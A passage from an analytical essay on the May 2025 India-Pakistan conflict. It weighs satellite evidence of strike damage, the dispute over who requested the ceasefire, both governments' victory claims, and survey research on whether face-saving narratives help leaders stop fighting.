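The Indian air force released satellite images of nine of the eleven sites, which it had not done after Balakot. Commercial images confirmed attacks at most of the air bases, including one for which India had published nothing.

| Site | What India hit | Indian government images | Commercial images by late May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nur Khan | Two mobile control centres | Yes | Damage |
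| Sargodha | Runway | Yes | Damage, with repairs visible on 11 May |
| Rahim Yar Khan | Runway | Yes | Damage |
| Sukkur, Bholari, Jacobabad | Large hangars | Yes | Damage |
| Murid | Command building near the drone complex | No | Damage |
| Chunian, Arifwala, Pasrur | Radars | Yes | None known to Clary |
| Rafiqui | Air base | No | None known to Clary |

The Washington Post reviewed more than two dozen satellite images and videos and found heavy damage to three hangars, two runways and two mobile buildings across at least six airfields. Daily Excelsior reprinted the analysis in *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure*. Some of the sites were 100 miles inside Pakistan. The strike on Murid took longer to confirm. The Week's *Operation Sindoor* (2025) reported on 28 May that an imagery analyst had found a building there with part of its roof collapsed inward.

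Pakistan's own notices and statements support parts of this record. On 10 May it announced that the runway at Rahim Yar Khan was out of use, according to The EurAsian Times' *Nearly 20% Of Pakistan Air Force Infra “Knocked Out”*. It acknowledged strikes that night in three places, Rawalpindi, Chakwal and Shorkot, which are the locations of the Nur Khan, Murid and Rafiqui bases. India published no pictures of Murid or Rafiqui, so Pakistan's admission is stronger evidence than India's that India attacked them. Pakistan's air force also said it had successfully defended Rafiqui, which is plausible because nobody has produced an image of damage there.

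India's attack was accurate, but it did not put the Pakistani air force out of action. Jeffrey Lewis, the specialist who had found no bomb damage at Balakot, concluded that the bases had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". The New York Times gave India a "clear edge" in hitting military targets, as NDTV reported, but found the damage far more contained than either side claimed. Nukta examined an Indian claim to have destroyed 20 per cent of the Pakistani air force's assets. The published images fall far short of supporting that figure. The hangars at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad could have held aircraft, but Clary found no clear evidence that India hit any.

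Later pictures of Nur Khan are harder to interpret. On 25 May IANS's *Op-Sindoor* reported that the whole complex next to the point of impact was gone, and took this to mean that the strike had done more damage than analysts first thought. But Pakistan may have cleared the buildings itself. If so, its engineers presumably judged them not worth repairing, which suggests fairly serious damage inside, but this is indirect evidence.

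There is much less visible evidence of damage from Pakistan's attack. India acknowledged limited damage at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj. All four are on Pakistan's list of 15, so the two governments agree on where some of the attacks took place but not on how much damage they did. Clary found no photograph or satellite image that showed meaningful damage at any Indian base, although the evidence for one building at Udhampur is ambiguous. Pakistani briefers said they had "loads of pictures" of Indian military targets, but no picture of a disabled S-400 has emerged. Indian media reported that Pakistan fired a cruise missile at the system and missed.

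The public saw nearly all of this evidence after the fighting ended. India's images were public by 12 May, the two American newspapers published their analyses on 14 May, and the pictures of Murid appeared about two weeks later. On the day of the ceasefire, people in both countries knew that India had struck air bases, because the explosions at Nur Khan had woken residents of Islamabad, but they did not know how much the strikes had destroyed.

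### How much damage a government can hide

Clary compares the damage in each country by whether its government could have hidden it. India's strikes caused more damage than Pakistan could easily hide, and it appeared in both residents' videos and commercial images. If Pakistan damaged anything in India, the damage was small enough for the Indian government to hide. The lack of pictures from India therefore limits how much damage Pakistan's missiles could have done, but it does not prove that they failed.

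The limit is much tighter for a large claim than for a small one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that India could hide serious damage at any one base with a probability of 0.8, and that success at one base did not affect the chances at another. It would then hide damage at a single base four times out of five. The probability of hiding it at all 15 would be

0.8^15 ≈ 0.035,

or about one chance in 28. Pakistan's claim of major damage at 15 bases therefore looks very weak, while a claim to have wrecked one radar would be hard to rule out.

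The assumption of independence may favor India too much. If satellite firms took or released few sharp images of Indian bases that week, that shortage could hide damage at many of them. The New York Times called the available images of the sites Pakistan named "limited", though it found no clear damage even at bases where other evidence suggested some military action.

Warhead size also affects whether damage is visible in satellite images. The largest Pakistani drone that Clary could identify from debris in India, the Turkish-made Yiha-III, carries perhaps a tenth as much explosive as an Indian cruise missile, or less. A hit by one might leave nothing that a satellite could detect. India's small drones may likewise have damaged Pakistani radars without leaving a visible mark. But Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry warheads closer in size to those of India's cruise missiles, so a hit on a base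 should have been visible. Clary thinks it more likely than not that India intercepted many or all of them, or that they missed.

India could not keep three aircraft crash sites out of the news for even a day on 7 May, which is another reason to doubt that it concealed much. Damage inside an air base is easier to hide, though, because villagers can't walk in and photograph it. Most likely, Pakistan did minor damage at a few bases, roughly as India admitted, and its list of 15 is badly exaggerated.

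### Nur Khan

The strike on Nur Khan destroyed little but was the most dangerous of the conflict. The Federal's *NYT, Washington Post analysed Indo-Pak military clash; here's what they found* repeats the Post's finding that India had destroyed two mobile control centres there. The danger came from the base's location, less than 25 kilometres from Islamabad and in the same city as the army's headquarters. The Strategic Plans Division, which plans for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has its offices in the same military cantonment, a little over a kilometre from the base.

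A Pakistani commander who heard the explosions could not have known in the first minutes whether India was targeting two vehicles or the people who would order a nuclear launch. The use of BrahMos missiles was no reassurance, since they can carry a nuclear warhead, according to Crisis Group. McClafferty considers this strike the crisis's greatest risk of inadvertent escalation, meaning that India could have crossed a Pakistani threshold without intending to.

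Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike on Nur Khan was not an attack on nuclear facilities. One said the location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Bharti made a similar point at his briefing when he paused to remind reporters that "Chaklala is Islamabad", calling the base by the name of its cantonment. Brookings judges that the damage was limited but the choice of target showed India's willingness to threaten assets "close to the heart of the state".

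A 1988 agreement bars India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and some of McClafferty's interviewees credit it with keeping the crisis below the nuclear threshold. It does not cover an ordinary air base near nuclear planners, or one that might house nuclear-capable aircraft.

This strike was harder for Pakistan to deny than the 2016 raids because residents of the capital had heard it. In the earlier calculation, it lowered p, the probability that Pakistan's leaders could persuade the public they had won. It also raised C, the expected harm from another round, because the next strike might hit the nuclear command itself. The lower p gave Pakistan a reason to retaliate, while the higher C gave it a reason to stop. A Pakistani defence analyst told Crisis Group that the strike on Nur Khan was the main reason Pakistan attacked more forcefully that night.

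At about 8 a.m. Indian time, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. Pakistan appears to have announced the meeting as a signal, then withdrawn it once talks were progressing, but Clary could not establish the exact order of events.

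American officials became particularly concerned after the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. But the strike cannot have been the original cause of their alarm, because Vance had telephoned Modi several hours earlier, at about 9.30 p.m. on 9 May, to warn of a "dramatic escalation".

Social media users also claimed that India had bombed an alleged nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. The evidence was minimal, and at least one of the videos came from another conflict. The Indian air force denied the strike, although some of its supporters wanted to credit it with one. The ceasefire was already in force, so the denial could not have helped to end the fighting, but it avoided leaving Pakistan with a public claim that India had attacked its nuclear weapons.

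### Who asked for the ceasefire

Each government says the other asked to stop fighting. Modi told Indians that Pakistan had been "pleading to the world" and that the Pakistani army had then contacted India's. Pakistan's military spokesman asked reporters to put on record that "Pakistan never requested a ceasefire". In Pakistan's account, India's military offered a ceasefire, American diplomacy helped arrange it, and Pakistan accepted.

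The known sequence of calls, in Indian time, gives each side something to cite:

| Time on 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 8.30 a.m. | Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and offers help in starting talks |
| 9.15 a.m. | Pakistan's director of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| About 11 a.m. | Indian officials say publicly that India will not escalate if Pakistan does the same |
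| By about 11.30 a.m. | Rubio speaks to India's foreign minister, who reportedly says any proposal must come through the military hotline |
| About noon | Pakistan repeats its request for a call through its mission in Delhi |
| 1.15 p.m. | The two directors speak briefly |
| 3.30 p.m. | They agree to a ceasefire from 5 p.m. |
| 5.25 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire, before either government has done so |

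Pakistan made the telephone calls, as India says. The times of the early calls come from newspaper reports citing Indian officials, but Clary also treats Pakistan's persistence as a sign that it wanted to stop fighting. India's official explanation for the unanswered call is that its officer was in meetings, but Clary thinks Delhi was probably deciding what he should say.

Pakistan's version has some basis too. India had said since 7 May that it would respond only to further Pakistani attacks, and repeated this on the morning of 10 May. Clary suggests that Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal, which would have been a defensible description of India's public position. Munir could then have believed he was accepting an offer, while the Indian officer who answered the phone believed he was receiving a request. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so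 this explanation of the two versions is only a possibility.

Having an intermediary helped both governments tell these stories. Rubio announced that India and Pakistan would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, which Pakistan could present as a gain because India had refused for decades to let outsiders into the Kashmir dispute. India denied agreeing to this. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) calls Pakistan's acceptance of the ceasefire as an American initiative "no more than a face-saving move". For India, admitting that Washington had arranged the truce would have undercut the claim that Indian force had compelled Pakistan to stop.

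Munir probably agreed to pursue a ceasefire before he knew what his missiles had hit. Clary notes that most of the crucial conversations took place long before either military could have completed a battle damage assessment. Pakistan's leaders may have felt that firing the missiles was enough to restore deterrence, whatever damage they did.

### Two victories at home

Indian television ran the headline "Pakistan Surrenders" within minutes of the ceasefire. *India and Pakistan both claim victory* (Chance, 2025), a CNN analysis, describes crowds in Islamabad celebrating at the same time and burning an effigy of Modi. Sharif told them Pakistan's jets had "silenced India's guns" in a few hours.

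Modi gave his account in a televised speech on 12 May (Embassy of India, Helsinki, *English rendering of PM's Address to the Nation*, 2025). He repeated India's casualty claim for the first night, and said that Pakistani drones and missiles fell "like straws" before India's defences and that India damaged air bases of which Pakistan "was very proud". He did not mention the lost jets.

He then announced a "new normal" in which India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would treat governments that sponsored terrorism the same as those who planned the attacks. This turned the victory claim into a promise about the next crisis, and so into a likely commitment trap. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, soon said that "quid pro quo plus", Pakistan's policy of giving more than an equal reply, was also the "new normal".

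Modi also said that India had only suspended its operation. Crisis Group links this to disappointment among his own supporters, some of whom thought India had abandoned the fight from a position of strength. The government had raised their hopes of beating Pakistan. The earlier calculation assumes that a victory claim makes stopping easier if people believe it, but some people seem to have believed this one so firmly that they saw no reason to stop. By calling the ceasefire a pause, Modi could tell them that India had given nothing up.

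Pakistan's government celebrated its claimed victory more elaborately. The military announced on 12 May that it had "delivered the promise made to our people", and by then it had acknowledged 11 dead and 78 wounded servicemen. On 16 May the country held an official day of thanksgiving. President Zardari's *Message on the occasion of Thanksgiving Day* (2025) describes the operation of 10 May as a victory granted by God. Later that month the government promoted Munir to field marshal for his "strategic leadership and decisive role", the first time an elected Pakistani government had given an army chief that rank.

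The opposition party of Imran Khan, the former prime minister, also praised the armed forces despite its struggle with the military leadership, and Khan wrote that Pakistan's soldiers had "defeated Modi". Party statements and celebrating crowds are weaker evidence of what most people believed than a survey would be. But Khan had good reason to embarrass the generals and still endorsed their account, which suggests that he thought disputing it would win him no votes. Munir's position was also much stronger than Nawaz Sharif's had been after Kargil, when the official story left the prime minister in conflict with his own army.

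Besides making claims about aircraft and bases, Pakistani officials and analysts said that deterrence had held. In their view, Pakistan had matched India with conventional weapons, and India had failed to gain control of the escalation. South Asian Voices quotes a Pakistani claim to have set a new "redline of strategic conventional deterrence". The claim that deterrence held is difficult to test, because Pakistan can count any attack India did not make as one it deterred. India did not send troops across the international border, and it stopped after one night of strikes on air bases. But it had just bombed more of Pakistan's military than at any time since 1971, so Pakistan had not deterred air strikes.

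Pakistan's account of the conflict was unchanged a year later, even though satellite images of its hangars had been public for almost all of that time. In *Message of President Asif Ali Zardari on the First Anniversary of Maarka-e-Haq* (2026), Zardari says that Pakistan "did not blink". Maarka-e-Haq is Pakistan's name for the whole conflict. The News' *Military vows stronger response to any hostility on Marka-e-Haq anniversary* (2026) reports that the armed forces used the anniversary to threaten a more forceful response next time.

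### What Pakistan could have said without 7 May

The May 2026 article in South Asian Voices attributes this result to the order of events. Pakistan succeeded early, when it shot down Indian jets, and India succeeded late, when it hit the air bases, so each government could build its story around a different part of the conflict. The article concludes that such an outcome may depend on the course of a particular crisis and may not recur.

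One way to test the argument is to ask what Pakistan could have told its public on 10 May if the first night's air battle had not happened. It could not have denied the strikes on its bases, but it could have said truthfully that the bases remained in use and pointed to the repairs at Sargodha. It could also have repeated its claim of major damage at 15 Indian bases, stressed that a smaller country had stood up to a larger one, and welcomed the American offer of talks. Many Pakistanis might have accepted this account, since the government had considerable influence over what they heard and few could check the claimed damage in India for themselves.

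Without the wreckage of the Indian jets, Pakistan would have had no success that outsiders could confirm. It would have relied on disputed claims of damage, and the evidence against those claims grew within days. Khan's party would have found it much easier to question what the armed forces had achieved, and Pakistan's leaders would have had a stronger reason to attack again before accepting a ceasefire. The wreckage gave them a separate success that images of damaged Pakistani hangars could not disprove.

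The comparison is imperfect because if India had lost no aircraft on 7 May, it might not have attacked Pakistan's air defences so hard over the next two days, and there might have been no strikes on air bases to explain away. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why the two stories could coexist than for predicting how the conflict would otherwise have ended.

It also gives too little weight to Pakistan's missile attack on 10 May. Shooting down Indian jets on the first night had not been enough to let Pakistan stop. The missile attack gave it the retaliation it had promised, even though the missiles seem to have achieved very little. Pakistan based its victory claim on both the confirmed shootdowns and the retaliation, and the public did not need proof that the retaliation had done much damage.

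India gained more from the order of events. If it had stopped on 7 May, photographs of a Rafale's tail would have competed for attention with its strikes on militant sites. By 10 May it could say that its air force had recovered, worked out how to get through Pakistan's defences and then done so at will. General Chauhan admitted the loss of jets only on 31 May, after Indians had seen the pictures of Pakistan's air bases.

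The two victory claims were not equally strong. Grare judges that the strategic outcome favoured India, though he finds the political outcome debatable, partly because Trump offered to mediate over Kashmir. To stop fighting, Pakistan's leaders needed the public to believe only that Pakistan had hurt India and had answered the last Indian attack. Pakistan had in fact hurt India, and few Pakistanis could check how much the retaliation had achieved.

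## Whether disputed damage caused the stand-downs

In every clash from Korea to May 2025, at least one government had an account of events that made stopping less embarrassing. This is limited evidence that such accounts caused the stand-downs, because no case shows what leaders do without one. The differences between the cases are more informative.

| Clash | Route | How visible the damage was | When contrary evidence came out | Outside involvement | How soon fighting stopped |
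|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–1953 | Denial of who was flying | Air war public, Soviet role hidden | A reporter's account in 1951, veterans from 1989 | Armistice talks | After more than two years |
| Zhenbao, 1969 | Disputed damage, separate successes | Outsiders could see nothing | Mostly decades later | Direct talks in October | About two weeks on the island, though the crisis lasted until October |
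| Kargil, 1999 | Denial of who was fighting | Battle public, soldiers' identity obscured | June 1999, during the fighting | United States | About two months |
| September 2016 | Denial of the event | Almost nothing to see | Still disputed | United States passed on India's assurances | One night |
| Balakot, 2019 | Disputed damage, then separate successes | Craters visible, madrasa closed to reporters | From the day of the stand-down | United States, United Arab Emirates | Two days |
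| May 2025 | Separate successes, disputed damage | Wrecked jets and hangars | Same day for the jets, 12–14 May for the air bases | United States | Four days |

Each clash between India and Pakistan since 2016 has lasted longer than the one before, and the damage has been easier to see. This is consistent with the idea that doubt about damage helps leaders stop, but India also used more force each time, and a heavier attack leaves more visible damage and gives the other side more reason to reply. The older cases don't fit the pattern. Moscow and Washington kept the Soviet pilots' role in Korea largely hidden for decades, yet that war lasted the longest of all the cases.

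Pakistan's behaviour in 2016 and 2019 is a closer comparison. In 2016 it denied the Indian raids and did not retaliate. In 2019 it acknowledged the bombing, said the bombs had hit nothing, and attacked the next day. Pakistanis were furious that India had bombed a place outside Kashmir, according to South Asian Voices (2025), and journalists demanded that the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, explain why Pakistan had not shot the jets down. Saying that the bombs had missed did not answer that question, so disputing the damage did not spare Pakistan's leaders the pressure to retaliate, though it may have let them choose a smaller attack. The comparison is imperfect because India sent soldiers on foot in 2016 and aircraft in 2019.

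### Fair's argument about convenient falsehoods

In the Defense One article on Kargil and Balakot, the political scientist C. Christine Fair made the best-known case that disputed damage helped cause the stand-downs. In both crises an Indian government faced an election within months and could not risk looking weak, while Pakistan's leaders could not risk an open defeat. Fair argues that inaccurate accounts gave both a way out. In 2019 Indians could celebrate destroying a training camp and downing an F-16, while Pakistanis could celebrate chasing off the Indian jets and shooting one down. Imran Khan also won praise abroad for returning the pilot, though Fair points out that international law required it.

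Pakistan did not need a falsehood to claim success in 2019, because it had shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. India had lost the last exchange, and its claims about the camp and the F-16 were probably both untrue. If disputed damage mattered to that stand-down, it mattered mainly to Modi, who had to decide whether to attack again. In May 2025 the positions were reversed. India had just hit Pakistan's air bases, and Pakistan's claim to have caused major damage at 15 Indian bases was the doubtful one. In both crises, the government that had done worse in the latest exchange had more use for an unverifiable claim.

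Fair infers the effect of these stories from the governments' motives for wanting them. Both governments had good reasons to want the stories, and both stopped fighting, but this doesn't show that they would have kept fighting otherwise. For Kargil, there is a strong alternative explanation, which is that India was already retaking the posts.

The Stimson Center's analysis of Balakot calls an outcome in which both sides can claim victory "the best possible solution". One can agree that this ending is preferable without believing that the claims produced it. The analysis also calls public opinion the "only possible joker in the pack", because leaders may make decisions mainly to satisfy popular anger. That supports Fair's reasoning, since a public that thinks it has won is less likely to demand another attack.

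But the same analysis describes violence that stayed limited without grand claims of victory. In 2020 there were 5,133 reported ceasefire violations along the Line of Control, about 14 a day, which killed 30 civilians and 29 security personnel. The two armies had come to tolerate that level of fighting. Victory claims may be needed only when an attack is large enough to draw national attention.

### What the interviews found

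The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, published the most direct study of how the May 2025 conflict ended. For the study, McClafferty held 30 semi-structured online interviews with experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan, and compared their answers with speeches, official statements, press reports and later writing from both countries.

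McClafferty started from an earlier BASIC report, which listed four things that, along with a shared fear of nuclear war, had helped contain past crises: outside mediation, confidence-building measures such as the military hotline, face-saving narratives, and "intimate enmity", meaning close historical and cultural ties alongside the hostility. McClafferty found the first three at work in May 2025. On face-saving narratives, McClafferty cites 12 interviewees, some from each country, who observed that a domestic story of success let each government signal that it had met its objectives without seeming to back down.

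McClafferty nevertheless writes that there is no evidence that these narratives were decisive. The study supports this with an earlier BASIC commentary rather than with the interviews. The interviews could hardly have settled the matter, because the participants were well placed to explain how each country's experts understood the crisis but did not include the leaders who decided to stop. An expert who says that victory claims helped is offering a theory about those leaders, much as Fair does. McClafferty's finding therefore leaves open the possibility that the claims made some difference.

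The study also found that the dominant view in India was that India had won, forcing Pakistan to step down by showing more willingness to escalate. Indians who hold this view think the fighting stopped because India won, and don't regard the victory claim as a cover for stopping. If Modi's advisers believed this too, it is hard to separate the effect of a face-saving story from the effect of having achieved their aims.

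### What each explanation predicts about timing

People in both countries were unsure about the damage throughout the four days of fighting in May 2025, so that uncertainty cannot by itself explain why the fighting stopped on 10 May and not on 8 May. Most rival explanations have an advantage here because they involve something that changed.

The stand-downs came soon after the most frightening moments, as we would expect if fear of nuclear war ended the fighting. India struck Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear planners, at about 2.30 a.m. on 10 May 2025, and Pakistan's director of military operations tried to telephone his Indian counterpart less than seven hours later. In 2019 the reported missile threats came on the evening of 27 February, and Prime Minister Imran Khan announced the captured Indian pilot's release the next afternoon. The Sino-Soviet talks of October 1969 also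 followed the peak of the nuclear alarm.

But in May 2025 Pakistan fired its own missiles that night before it asked to talk, so fear did not lead directly to restraint. Clary's Stimson Center study found less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that he had been confident the strike on Nur Khan would not lead to nuclear war, because "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly".

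If American pressure caused the stand-down, the stand-down should have followed Washington's intervention. Rubio's calls on 8 May had no visible effect, and India began striking air bases only about four hours after Vance called Modi on the evening of 9 May. Rubio's conversation with Munir the next morning fits far better, since Pakistan first tried to reach the Indian officer about 45 minutes later. Yusuf and Zeb credit the United States with helping to end five South Asian nuclear crises as a mediator. In its analysis of Balakot, the Stimson Center had expected that the United States would not play this role in future crises, because no outside power was neutral enough for both countries to trust. But eight of McClafferty's interviewees thought that May 2025 had restored Pakistan's trust in the United States as a mediator.

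American pressure is hard to separate from nuclear fear, because Washington tends to press hardest when it is most alarmed. McClafferty cites a newspaper report that intelligence about an Indian BrahMos launch made American officials fear nuclear escalation. What Rubio offered is also unclear, and ten interviewees said the details of the way out were still unknown.

The hotline explains less about why the fighting stopped. The two armies had it throughout, and they fought for three more days after 7 May, when India says it used the line to offer to stop. On 10 May the Indian officer did not take the first call, and the two officers did not speak until four hours later. McClafferty concludes that the hotline lets officers settle the terms once political leaders have decided to stop, and 13 interviewees made similar points. A working hotline was still worth having, because in some earlier crises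 the line went unused when each side feared that the other would use it to deceive.

The remaining explanation is that each government stopped once it had achieved its aim. India said it was ready to stop after its first strikes, and Pakistan sought a ceasefire within hours of firing its missiles. This also explains why shooting down the jets on 7 May was not enough for Pakistan. The argument is circular when analysts infer a government's aims from when it stopped, as they often do. But Pakistan's spokesman had said on 9 May, before Pakistan stopped, that India "should take a hit". The explanation fits India's behaviour in 2019 less well, because India stopped after losing a jet and its pilot.

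### A condition can matter without being the trigger

The earlier calculation helps to separate what made a stand-down possible from what set it off. A leader stops if

L(1 − p) + D < C,

where L is the support lost in a visible defeat, p the chance that the public believes the victory claim, D the future harm from letting the rival attack cheaply, and C the cost of another round. Suppose that on 8 May Pakistan's leaders faced an L of 10, a p of 0.9, a D of 5 and a C of 4. The left side is 6, so they fight on. By the morning of 10 May their missile attack has cut D to 2, and the strike on Nur Khan has raised C to 7. That strike has also embarrassed them, so p has fallen to 0.7. The left side is now 5, which is less than 7, and they stop.

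In this invented example, the leaders stop even though their victory claim has become less believable, so the claim did not trigger the decision. They still needed it, because if p had fallen below 0.5, the left side would have exceeded 7 and they would have fought on. They could have stopped without a believable claim only if fear had pushed C above 12. The dispute about causes therefore depends largely on how frightened the leaders were, and nobody has published a record that would show this.

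Sharp images of intact roofs at Balakot appeared in March 2019, and pictures of damaged Pakistani air bases appeared within four days of the 2025 ceasefire, but neither restarted the fighting. If leaders had been able to stop only because the public was unsure about the damage, one might expect the images to have created at least some pressure to resume. This is modest evidence that disputed damage did not play a large role. It isn't conclusive, because public anger had cooled by then and many people in both countries never accepted what the images showed.

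### How much publics punish a retreat

Leaders have little need to claim victory if their publics hardly mind when they back down. Historians have found few clear cases of publics punishing leaders for backing down, but that may be because leaders who expect punishment avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different versions of the same invented crisis.

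Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, offered the first direct evidence of this kind. Americans read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to intervene but did not. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower in the second group. Tomz found such a penalty under a wide range of conditions.

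In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online, divided into six groups of about 370. Some groups read that the president had acted inconsistently because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
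| Threatened force, then did nothing | 29% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

A president who made an empty threat was 22 points less popular than one who stayed out from the start. But a president who gave a good explanation for backing down was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on their own, and intelligence had a slightly larger effect. Respondents also punished a president who broke a promise to stay out, though less severely, which suggests that they dislike inconsistency as well as retreat.

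A leader deciding whether to stop also has to consider the consequences of continuing. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) criticises earlier work for measuring the penalty for backing down without comparing it with the penalty for going to war, and measures approval for every outcome, including war. In Levy and colleagues' results, the president who carried out the threat was 24 points more popular than the one who dropped it. But respondents did not learn how the intervention went or how many soldiers died, so the comparison probably makes fighting look more popular than it would be.

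Explaining a decision to back down seems to work even for divisive leaders. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this explanation from him.

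These results somewhat weaken the case that disputed damage caused the stand-downs. A leader who can say that stopping was in the country's interest does not need to convince anyone that the enemy suffered heavy damage. Modi and Khan both had such explanations. Modi could say that India had attacked terrorists and had no quarrel with Pakistan's army, and Khan could call the pilot's release a gesture of peace.

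### What an opponent can do to help

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked for ways Chinese leaders could make concessions easier in a territorial dispute. Their 2015 survey experiment in China described an invented conflict with Japan. The responses suggested that leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, or stressing what a war would cost the economy. American military threats, however, could make the public more hostile.

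Two of these findings suggest how a state can make it easier for an opponent to concede. It can leave room for a mediator, so that the opponent's leader appears to be answering a neutral request rather than an enemy's demand, and it can avoid public threats or ask its allies to avoid them. Pakistan's government used mediation this way in May 2025, when it presented the ceasefire as an American initiative. India could not do so as easily, because it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir. This may be one reason its government insisted so firmly that Pakistan had asked for the fighting to stop.

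### Surveys in India and Pakistan

South Asian surveys are less reassuring than the American ones. *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* describes an experiment with 1,823 people in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Respondents were placed in the position of a country provoked by a rival, and support for escalating was higher than support for de-escalating. The theory of audience costs concerns pressure that leaders create through their own statements, but in Punjab the rival's action was enough to create pressure, even when the leader had made no threats during the crisis. A victory claim is therefore more valuable to Pakistani leaders than the American experiments imply, because the Pakistani public already wants a response.

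In face-to-face interviews with 2,513 people in India, Charaniya told some of them about an earlier dispute that India had settled peacefully. This modestly increased their support for peaceful settlements with India's neighbours. A terrorist attack during a survey also let Charaniya compare 1,113 people interviewed before and after it. Violence in Kashmir made people more hawkish and sharply lowered their opinion of neighbouring countries. Reminders of past peace therefore changed attitudes much less than fresh violence did, and Indian leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack in the days when hostility is highest.

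Leaders cannot always persuade their supporters to give up such hostility. Good Authority reports that politicians in Modi's party tried to play down India's border conflict with China, another nuclear-armed rival, but the party's voters viewed China much as other voters did. Even so, the government long avoided a serious escalation. Modi dominated national politics and most of the media supported him, so he could apparently disappoint some of his voters without much political risk.

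### How far the experiments carry over

In most of the experiments with clear effect sizes, Americans judged an American president in a distant war between two other countries. Indians and Pakistanis in May 2025 were judging a response to deaths in their own country, caused by a familiar enemy. Levy and colleagues' sample was also unusually young, with 86 per cent of respondents under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. They found similar results across subgroups, but that is weak evidence of how Indian or Pakistani voters would react.

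A more basic difference is that respondents in these experiments read, as a plain fact, that the president made a threat and did not carry it out. In a dual victory claim, the leader denies having backed down, and much of the public never learns otherwise. The experiments therefore come closest to measuring L, the support a leader loses if the public sees a retreat. They provide little evidence about p, the chance that the public believes it was a victory. The explanation in the experiment also goes unchallenged, since no opposition politician disputes the new information and respondents see no video of a burning jet.

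The approval a respondent reports a minute after reading a paragraph may not last until an election. The experiments make it plausible that leaders fear a penalty for retreat and that a good story reduces it, but we can't use the exact percentages to estimate how much support Modi or Sharif would have lost by retreating.

### The price in the next crisis

Even if victory claims help leaders to stop, they may make the next crisis worse. Fair raised this worry in Defense One in 2019. If India had destroyed the camp, Pakistan knew what India could do and might be more careful. If it had not, Pakistan had learned that it could support armed groups with few consequences, while Indians had come to overestimate their military strength and would expect more from the next punishment than their armed forces could safely deliver. Satellite images suggest that India had not destroyed the camp.

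Fair's prediction about Indian expectations has held up reasonably well. The ceasefire of May 2025 disappointed Modi's supporters because they believed India was winning easily. The prediction that attacks might come sooner looks weaker. More than six years passed between Pulwama and Pahalgam, the next attack that led India to strike Pakistan. Pakistan also denies any part in Pahalgam.

India's responses grew from raids on foot in 2016 to bombing one site in 2019 and striking 20 targets in 2025. According to McClafferty, two nuclear-armed states had never before fired missiles at each other's territory. India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement that divides the region's rivers and had stayed in force through every earlier crisis. Ten interviewees saw all this as existing trends accelerating. One said the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the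 two countries left off on 10 May.

It is harder to show that the victory claims caused this growth. They could have done so through a commitment trap. An interviewee told McClafferty that when leaders talk up war, their supporters will insist that they act on it. Leaders may also believe their own claims and conclude that a larger attack would be safe, as both militaries seem to have done after Balakot.

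Bisaria recalls that India's army chief promised a much bigger reprisal than in 2016. This suggests a commitment trap, because the army chief seems to have treated the earlier raids as a minimum. But the promise would also make sense if he had simply judged, on military grounds, that the raids had failed to prevent another attack. A government that privately thought its last operation had failed would have as much reason to do more as one that thought it had succeeded.

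Other things changed over the same years. India bought Rafales and developed better drones and cruise missiles, which let it hit distant targets without sending pilots across the border. American officials seemed to accept India's right to respond. The death tolls of the attacks that set off the crises do not explain the trend, since they went from 19 to 40 and then down to 26, although the killing of tourists, most of them apparently singled out as Hindus, may have caused more outrage than the deaths of soldiers. The trend also looks steep partly because it starts in 2016 and so leaves out Kargil, a much longer and bloodier fight than the raids of 2016 or the strikes of 2019.

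With only three crises, no method can separate these causes. The victory claims probably contributed by setting a minimum for the next response, as leaders in both countries have said publicly. But repeated attacks and better weapons would likely have pushed India towards larger strikes even if its government had claimed less success for the earlier ones.

### Since the ceasefire

The commitments have hardened since May 2025. Pakistan's government answered Modi's "new normal" that the only acceptable norm was respect for sovereignty, and its armed forces were still threatening a stronger response a year later. According to McClafferty, India believes it has room for conventional attacks below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistan believes it has closed that room. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis because it encourages both countries to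 accept more risk.

These statements support the part of the warning about promises, but the part about force is still a forecast. Ten months after the ceasefire, McClafferty wrote of the next confrontation as still to come, and Clary, in a Stimson Center study, expects crises between the two countries to keep getting more severe. The forecast would look doubtful if India answered another mass killing with a smaller response than in May 2025 and its leaders lost no support for doing so.

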